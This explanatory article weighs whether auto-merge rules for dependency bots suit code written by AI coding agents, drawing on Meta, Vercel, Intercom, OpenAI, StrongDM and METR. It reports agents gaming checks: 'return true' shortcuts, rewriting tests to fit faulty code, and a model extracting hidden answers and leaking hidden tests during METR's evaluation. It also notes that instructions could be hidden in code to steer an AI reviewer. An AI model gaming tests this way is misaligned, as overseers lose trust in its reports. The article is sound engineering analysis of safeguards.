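A person has to start the process, and GitHub advises users to always review the result, check that the tests pass and confirm that the fix is appropriate. But as with a bot's pull request, the repository's settings determine whether anyone must approve the change before it merges.

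The announcement mentions repairing tests but not rescanning for the vulnerability, the step where Claude Code most often failed in Snyk's study. GitHub included that step in a related product for flaws in a project's own code. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes an agent that repeats the original analysis to confirm that the alert is gone before it opens a pull request for review.

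Snyk's agent can ask the user to approve each fix, but the `--auto-approve` setting makes it apply every fix without asking, including upgrades that Snyk rates as likely to break the build. Pasiunaite and colleagues used that setting throughout their tests, so no human approved the fixes. The agent succeeded in 277 of 307 attempts (90.2 per cent), and the other 30 left a vulnerability in place or broke the project.

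## Applying the bots' merge rules to code an agent writes

A team that already auto-merges Dependabot's updates could extend its merge rule to a coding agent by adding the agent's account to the list of accepted authors. But the rule's other conditions suit published releases. A release has a version number, many projects install it within days, and the bot that proposes it normally edits only version files and lockfiles. A team can't count on any of this when an agent changes the project's own code.

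| Safeguard | What it relies on for bots | Does it hold for an agent's change? | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow update class | A version number and a predictable edit | Only where a program can confirm the type of change | Limits on files and size, and a classifier the agent doesn't control |
| Passing checks | Tests the bot doesn't edit | Partly, because the agent may write the tests or aim at passing them | Tests the agent can't read or change, and human approval of edits to tests |
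| Other users' experience | Many projects trying the same release | No, because the change exists in one repository | Release to a few users first |
| Delay | Scanners and users examining the release in the meantime | Hardly, unless something runs or reads the code | A waiting period with extra tests or a second review |
| Easy reversal | One commit that restores the old version | Often, if the change is small and nothing builds on it | Small changes, and switches that turn a feature off |

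### Sorting changes that have no version number

An agent usually writes the title and description of its own pull request, so a rule that accepts any change labelled "formatting fix" lets the agent classify its own work. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) describes a policy at Ona, which sells coding agents, that doesn't let even human engineers classify their own changes. An automated reviewer decides whether a change is low-risk. To qualify, the change must alter fewer than 1,000 lines and must not touch database migrations, infrastructure and CI settings, login and permission logic, audit logs and monitoring, or the definitions of data that services exchange.

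A program can check most of these conditions from file names and line counts. Changes to login logic are harder to detect, because that logic can be anywhere in the code. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a language model that reads each change and labels it high-risk or low-risk. Vercel, a web-hosting company, wants a person to review every change to authentication, payments or security. The model labelled 92 per cent of security changes high-risk. The other 8 per cent could have gone through as low-risk, though some of them may really have been low-risk. As a backstop, Vercel requires human approval for files on its code-owners list and for any pull request that changes 100 or more files.

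Meta's policy for automated edits depends on whether a language model writes them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains that a conventional program making the same edit throughout the codebase can get blanket approval, because engineers have vetted the edit itself. If a language model generates the edits, Meta assesses the risk of each one separately. A dependency bot is closer to the conventional program, and its merge rules were workable partly because it makes so few kinds of edit.

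### Tests that the agent can edit or aim at

An agent can make a failing test pass by editing the test or by writing code that satisfies it without doing the job, whereas Dependabot can only propose a version that works. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes this problem at the software company StrongDM, whose AI team doesn't allow people to write or review code. Early on, the agent took shortcuts such as `return true`, which makes a function report success whatever its input. McCarthy also warns that an agent can rewrite a test to match faulty code if the test is in the same repository.

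METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in June that cheating made it hard to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it included code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

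METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. An auto-merge rule that considers only whether the checks passed is like the scoring behind the 270-hour estimate, because it also accepts changes that passed by cheating.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust and notes that the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. The tasks came from an evaluation, so the result doesn't show how often an agent cheats in ordinary work.

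Evidence from ordinary work is more reassuring. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed traces of an agent with 95,759 that didn't, in 391 Java repositories. Within the same repository and for changes of similar size, the odds of modifying existing tests were 24 to 30 per cent lower with an agent, and the odds of deleting them 23 to 49 per cent lower. Agents also added new tests more often. This suggests that agents don't routinely weaken tests. But the study covered only merged pull requests, so it leaves out any tampering that reviewers rejected, and people had also taken part in the agents' work.

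Often, no existing test runs the agent's new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects' existing tests covered 61.5 per cent of the lines agents added in Java but only 27.0 per cent in Python. In 64.8 per cent of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the new lines. Where agents changed both code and tests, their tests increased coverage in 35.9 per cent of the Java pull requests and 22.5 per cent of the Python ones. The Java figure is low partly because many of the changes already had full coverage.

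Even good tests leave out much of what maintainers look for. In a study by METR (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models without knowing who had written them. Most had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. The maintainers would not have merged about half of those that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. They rejected some for poor style and others because the code broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem.

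METR needed the adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written solutions that the projects had already merged. The newest model tested was from late 2025, and no model could revise its work after feedback, so current agents may do better.

A team can make its checks harder to game by keeping some of them away from the agent. StrongDM uses "scenarios", descriptions of what a user should be able to do, which it often stores outside the codebase. Another language model judges the results. METR's examples suggest that hiding the tests isn't enough if the agent can search the machine that holds them or learn about them through repeated submissions. Meta instead blocks automatic merging for changes from any set of instructions whose name contains certain words, such as "test", because it wants a person to oversee changes to test infrastructure.

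*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product for which Codex wrote all the code, including the tests and the CI configuration. Passing a required check is weaker evidence there than it is for a Dependabot update, because Codex wrote both the change and the check.

### Waiting when nobody else has the code

An agent's pull request doesn't get the outside users and scanners that a new release does. If it stays open for three days and nobody reads or runs the code, the team learns nothing more about it. In a private repository, outside security companies can't look at the code either.

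At Meta, approved changes from agents wait for a configurable period, during which a person can still reject them. Adams and colleagues don't report how often anyone does. StrongDM uses the time before release to run thousands of scenarios an hour against replicas of services such as Slack and Jira.

Releasing a change to a small group first can stand in for other projects' experience, but it may miss rare faults. Suppose a fault affects one visit in 1,000, and the trial group makes 500 visits. The chance that the fault appears at least once is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent, so the team would probably miss it. A popular package might be used 500 times within minutes of its release.

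A cooldown still makes sense for packages an agent adds or updates. Lopopolo's team sometimes avoided a package by having Codex write the small part of the library the team needed. This removes the risk of a malicious release, but the team loses the bug reports and fixes that come from the library's other users.

### Undoing a change, and reading it first

Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more code than people can review, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo's team has few conditions that block a merge, and often reruns an unreliable test instead of letting it hold up work. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible for a team that produced less. The product was also an internal trial version with hundreds of users, so mistakes did less harm than they would in a bank's payment system.

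Even there, the engineers used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up poor code that Codex had written. They later gave much of this work to Codex. Most of its clean-up changes take less than a minute to review, and then merge automatically.

Reverting an agent's commit may be as easy as reverting a dependency update if no later code depends on it. If the agent has since merged more changes that use the new code, the team may have to undo those as well. A revert also can't recover customer data that somebody stole while a bug was live.

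In one respect, agents' changes are easier to check than dependency updates, whose new code usually isn't in the pull request. The pull request contains all the code an agent writes, so a person or a program can read every line before any of it runs. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* gives an example of what such a check can find. The customer-service software company was testing its AI reviewer on old pull requests when the reviewer objected to a one-line wording change. Staff thought the reviewer was wrong, but the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

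How much this visibility helps depends on the size of the change and on the reviewer. Intercom's reviewer doesn't approve large changes, so engineers have to split them. An AI reviewer could miss the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both use the same model. Somebody could also hide instructions to the reviewer in the code, so Vercel removes invisible characters from its classifier's input and never automatically approves changes from unfamiliar contributors.

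### Teams that merge without human review

Most of these teams combine several safeguards, and few separate agents' changes from people's in their results.

| Team | What needs no human review | Checks | Reverts and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Adams and colleagues) | Low-risk changes from approved tools and agents, and some from staff | Track record, risk score, AI review, automated validation | Reverts at a third of the rate of other changes, and incidents at a fiftieth |
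| Vercel | Changes that its classifier labels low-risk | AI classifier, code-owners list, limit on the number of files | 0 reverts in 671 changes, against 2 in 513 reviewed ones |
| Intercom | Small changes that its AI reviewer approves | Several specialised AI reviews | 0 reverts in a pilot of just over 100 changes |
| OpenAI product team (Lopopolo) | Any change | AI reviews, tests, linters | None given |
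| StrongDM (McCarthy) | All code | Scenarios, replicas of outside services | None given |
| Ona (Stark) | Low-risk changes, though a person still merges them | Six criteria, AI review | None given |

Meta has by far the most data. Its system reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Each set of instructions for Meta's agent must have had no production incidents and few reverts in the previous 60 days. Each set also has a daily limit on merges, which can rise to 2,000. A person must review any change to open-source code or to code covered by financial-reporting law before the system merges it.

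The difference in incident rates is largely what one would expect from this selection. A model scores each change for risk, and in an example from Adams and colleagues, the riskiest 10 per cent of changes contain 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. The other 90 per cent would then have about a thirteenth of the riskiest group's incident rate, whoever reviewed them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that changes were not assigned at random. Their totals also combine agents' changes with those made by people and conventional programs, so they don't give a failure rate for agents.

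A footnote in the paper says that experts examined the incidents, and it seems to mean that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That is better evidence for Meta's policy than the ratio, but the paper doesn't explain how the experts decided.

Vercel's comparison is closer, because both groups had the low-risk label. But engineers chose which changes to send for review, and they may have chosen the ones they were unsure about. Two reverts are also too few to compare. Both were of reviewed changes, which would happen about 19 per cent of the time even if review made no difference. Vercel puts the upper limit for the true revert rate of unreviewed changes at 0.6 per cent. It says an agent "reviews and merges" these changes, but it also describes engineers merging them later in the day, so the agent may often only approve them.

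Intercom reports that 497 pull requests went from Claude to production without a human reviewer in the first four weeks of the wider rollout. It doesn't say how many were reverted. If the true revert rate were 2 per cent, a pilot of 100 changes would have no reverts about 13 per cent of the time.

Intercom also reports revert rates of 0.53 per cent for AI-written backend code and 5.39 per cent for human-written code. The AI figure includes code that people approved. Agents drive more than 93 per cent of pull requests at Intercom, so the few that people still write by hand may be unusually difficult.

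Public projects also merge changes without review, but estimates of how often vary widely. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 50 per cent of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for people's own pull requests, about 14 per cent. But Amplifying, which tracks agents' public work on GitHub, gives 44.3 per cent for a sample of 230 from May and June 2026.

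A recorded review may not be independent either. In the data that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, the developer who had started the agent was the only person who looked at 40.1 per cent of the agent's pull requests. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer is counted as a reviewer or as the author.

### The case for extending auto-merge

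The best argument for auto-merging agents' changes is that people already approve many routine changes without adding anything. At Vercel, 52 per cent of approvals had no comments, and reviewers approved 18 per cent of pull requests in under five minutes. Non-bot accounts made 45 of the malicious axios merges. The one change that caused an incident during Vercel's trial altered how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled it high-risk, and a person approved it.

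Waiting for such approvals delays merging. At Vercel, the average time to merge a pull request fell from 29 hours to 10.9 hours under the new policy. At the messaging company Customer.io, the median fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes for changes that the AI approved, according to *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*. Reviewers who have fewer trivial changes to check can also spend more time on the others. At Vercel, the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 to 9.0 hours, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3 to 27.2 per cent.

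Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A reviewer who leaves no comment may have read the code and found nothing wrong. The rise in security concerns may be partly due to the classifier, which posts a warning on each high-risk change and so draws reviewers' attention to it. Authors may also take less care once they know that no colleague will read their work.

Ona's results suggest that a team can get most of the time savings without auto-merge. At Ona, AI approves low-risk changes, but a person merges each one. The median time from opening a change to merging it fell from 4.1 to 1.1 hours. The person may not catch many mistakes when merging, but is responsible for the merge, and responsibility was the Office of the Public Guardian's main concern about automatic updates.

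Agents' code also doesn't seem to fail more often than people's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 37,623 pull requests by five agents with similar ones by people. It found that projects reverted 6.1 per cent of Codex's changes, about half the rate for people's. The agents' code was less likely to contain certain signs of poor security, such as passwords written into the code.

In *AI-assisted PRs break main half as often as human ones*, Danjou reports a similar difference in 153,000 merges by about 160 teams that use Mergify, a service that tests approved changes together before merging them. Of the AI-assisted changes, 1.9 per cent failed this testing, compared with 4.4 per cent of other changes. The AI-assisted changes were larger on average, so size doesn't explain the difference. Danjou, whose company sells the service, concludes that teams should stop scrutinising AI-assisted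 code more than other code. But the figures count only failures that the tests detected. If agents are good at passing tests, their failure rate will be low even if their code contains as many mistakes that the tests miss as other code does.

### The case against

The main argument against this is that low revert rates are weak evidence about rare but serious mistakes. A team reverts a change when it notices a problem, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for months. Vercel's repository gets about 400 pull requests a week, and 58 per cent of them, or 232, need no human reviewer. At a revert rate of 0.6 per cent, the top of Vercel's range, about 1.4 of those would need reverting each week. That may be acceptable if they are changes to colours and help pages, but not if one of them lets strangers into customers' accounts.

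An agent can also repeat a mistake quickly. Lopopolo notes that Codex copies patterns already in the repository, including poor ones, which gradually makes the code worse. Two changes that pass their tests separately can also fail together, and this seems to happen more often when more people are working at once. In Danjou's figures, the failure rate was about one in 130 merges for teams of two to five engineers and one in eight for teams of more than forty. A few engineers running many agents might face the larger teams' rate, though nobody in these studies measured that. Testing each change against the latest code before merging it, as Renovate does with its own branches, would catch the conflicts that the tests can detect.

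Code review also teaches people about the code. If nobody reads an agent's changes for months, the team may not understand its own product when something breaks. Adams and colleagues studied this trade-off at Meta and found it favourable so far, but warned that this could change as more reviews become automatic. At Vercel, engineers still asked for reviews of 43 per cent of the low-risk changes, in some teams to share knowledge.

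These objections count against merging everything an agent writes, but they are weaker against a narrow class of changes that a program can verify, because mistakes there do little harm and a reviewer learns almost nothing from reading those changes. The objections also assume that human review would catch the serious mistakes, but the redirect change at Vercel got past a reviewer who had a warning. Intercom says people had reviewed and approved every product change that caused an outage there.

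### Three changes by one agent

Suppose a team adapts a rule like JHipster's, which accepted any Dependabot update that wasn't a major release. The team's version accepts any pull request from the agent's account that isn't a major update and passes the checks. The agent then opens three pull requests.

The first change reformats 600 lines of code across 40 files. It isn't a major update and the tests pass, so it merges. This is a good result, but the rule doesn't check whether the change only affects formatting. The team could confirm that by running its usual formatting tool on the old code and comparing the output with the agent's version. If the two are identical, nobody needs to read the 600 lines or wait three days before merging.

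The second moves a library from version 4.2.1 to 4.2.2. It also merges, as it would if Dependabot had proposed it. But a delay set in Dependabot doesn't apply to the agent, which may have installed a release that came out an hour ago. The agent could also have changed a test in the same pull request to make the new version pass. To apply the same limits to the agent as to the bot, the team can accept the update only if it changes just the version file and lockfile, and set the delay in the package manager. Or it can leave routine updates to Dependabot.

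The third changes four lines of login code. Users had complained that the site logged them out while they were working, so the agent changed the comparison that determines whether a session has expired. It also wrote a test to confirm that an active user stays logged in. All the tests pass, but the new comparison also accepts sessions that expired months ago, and none of the tests covers that case.

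The rule merges this change too. A size limit wouldn't stop it, because this is the smallest of the three changes. Waiting wouldn't help either, since users whose sessions last too long have no reason to complain. If someone uses an old session to get into an account, the team can revert the four lines but can't undo the intrusion.

GitHub's sample workflow would have held back the formatting fix and the login change, because it merges only the kinds of changes it lists. Ona's criteria and Vercel's policy would send the login change to a person. But a reviewer who sees four tidy lines, a new test and passing checks could easily approve it. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have to try logging in with an expired session, or the team would need a permanent test for that case that the agent can't edit.
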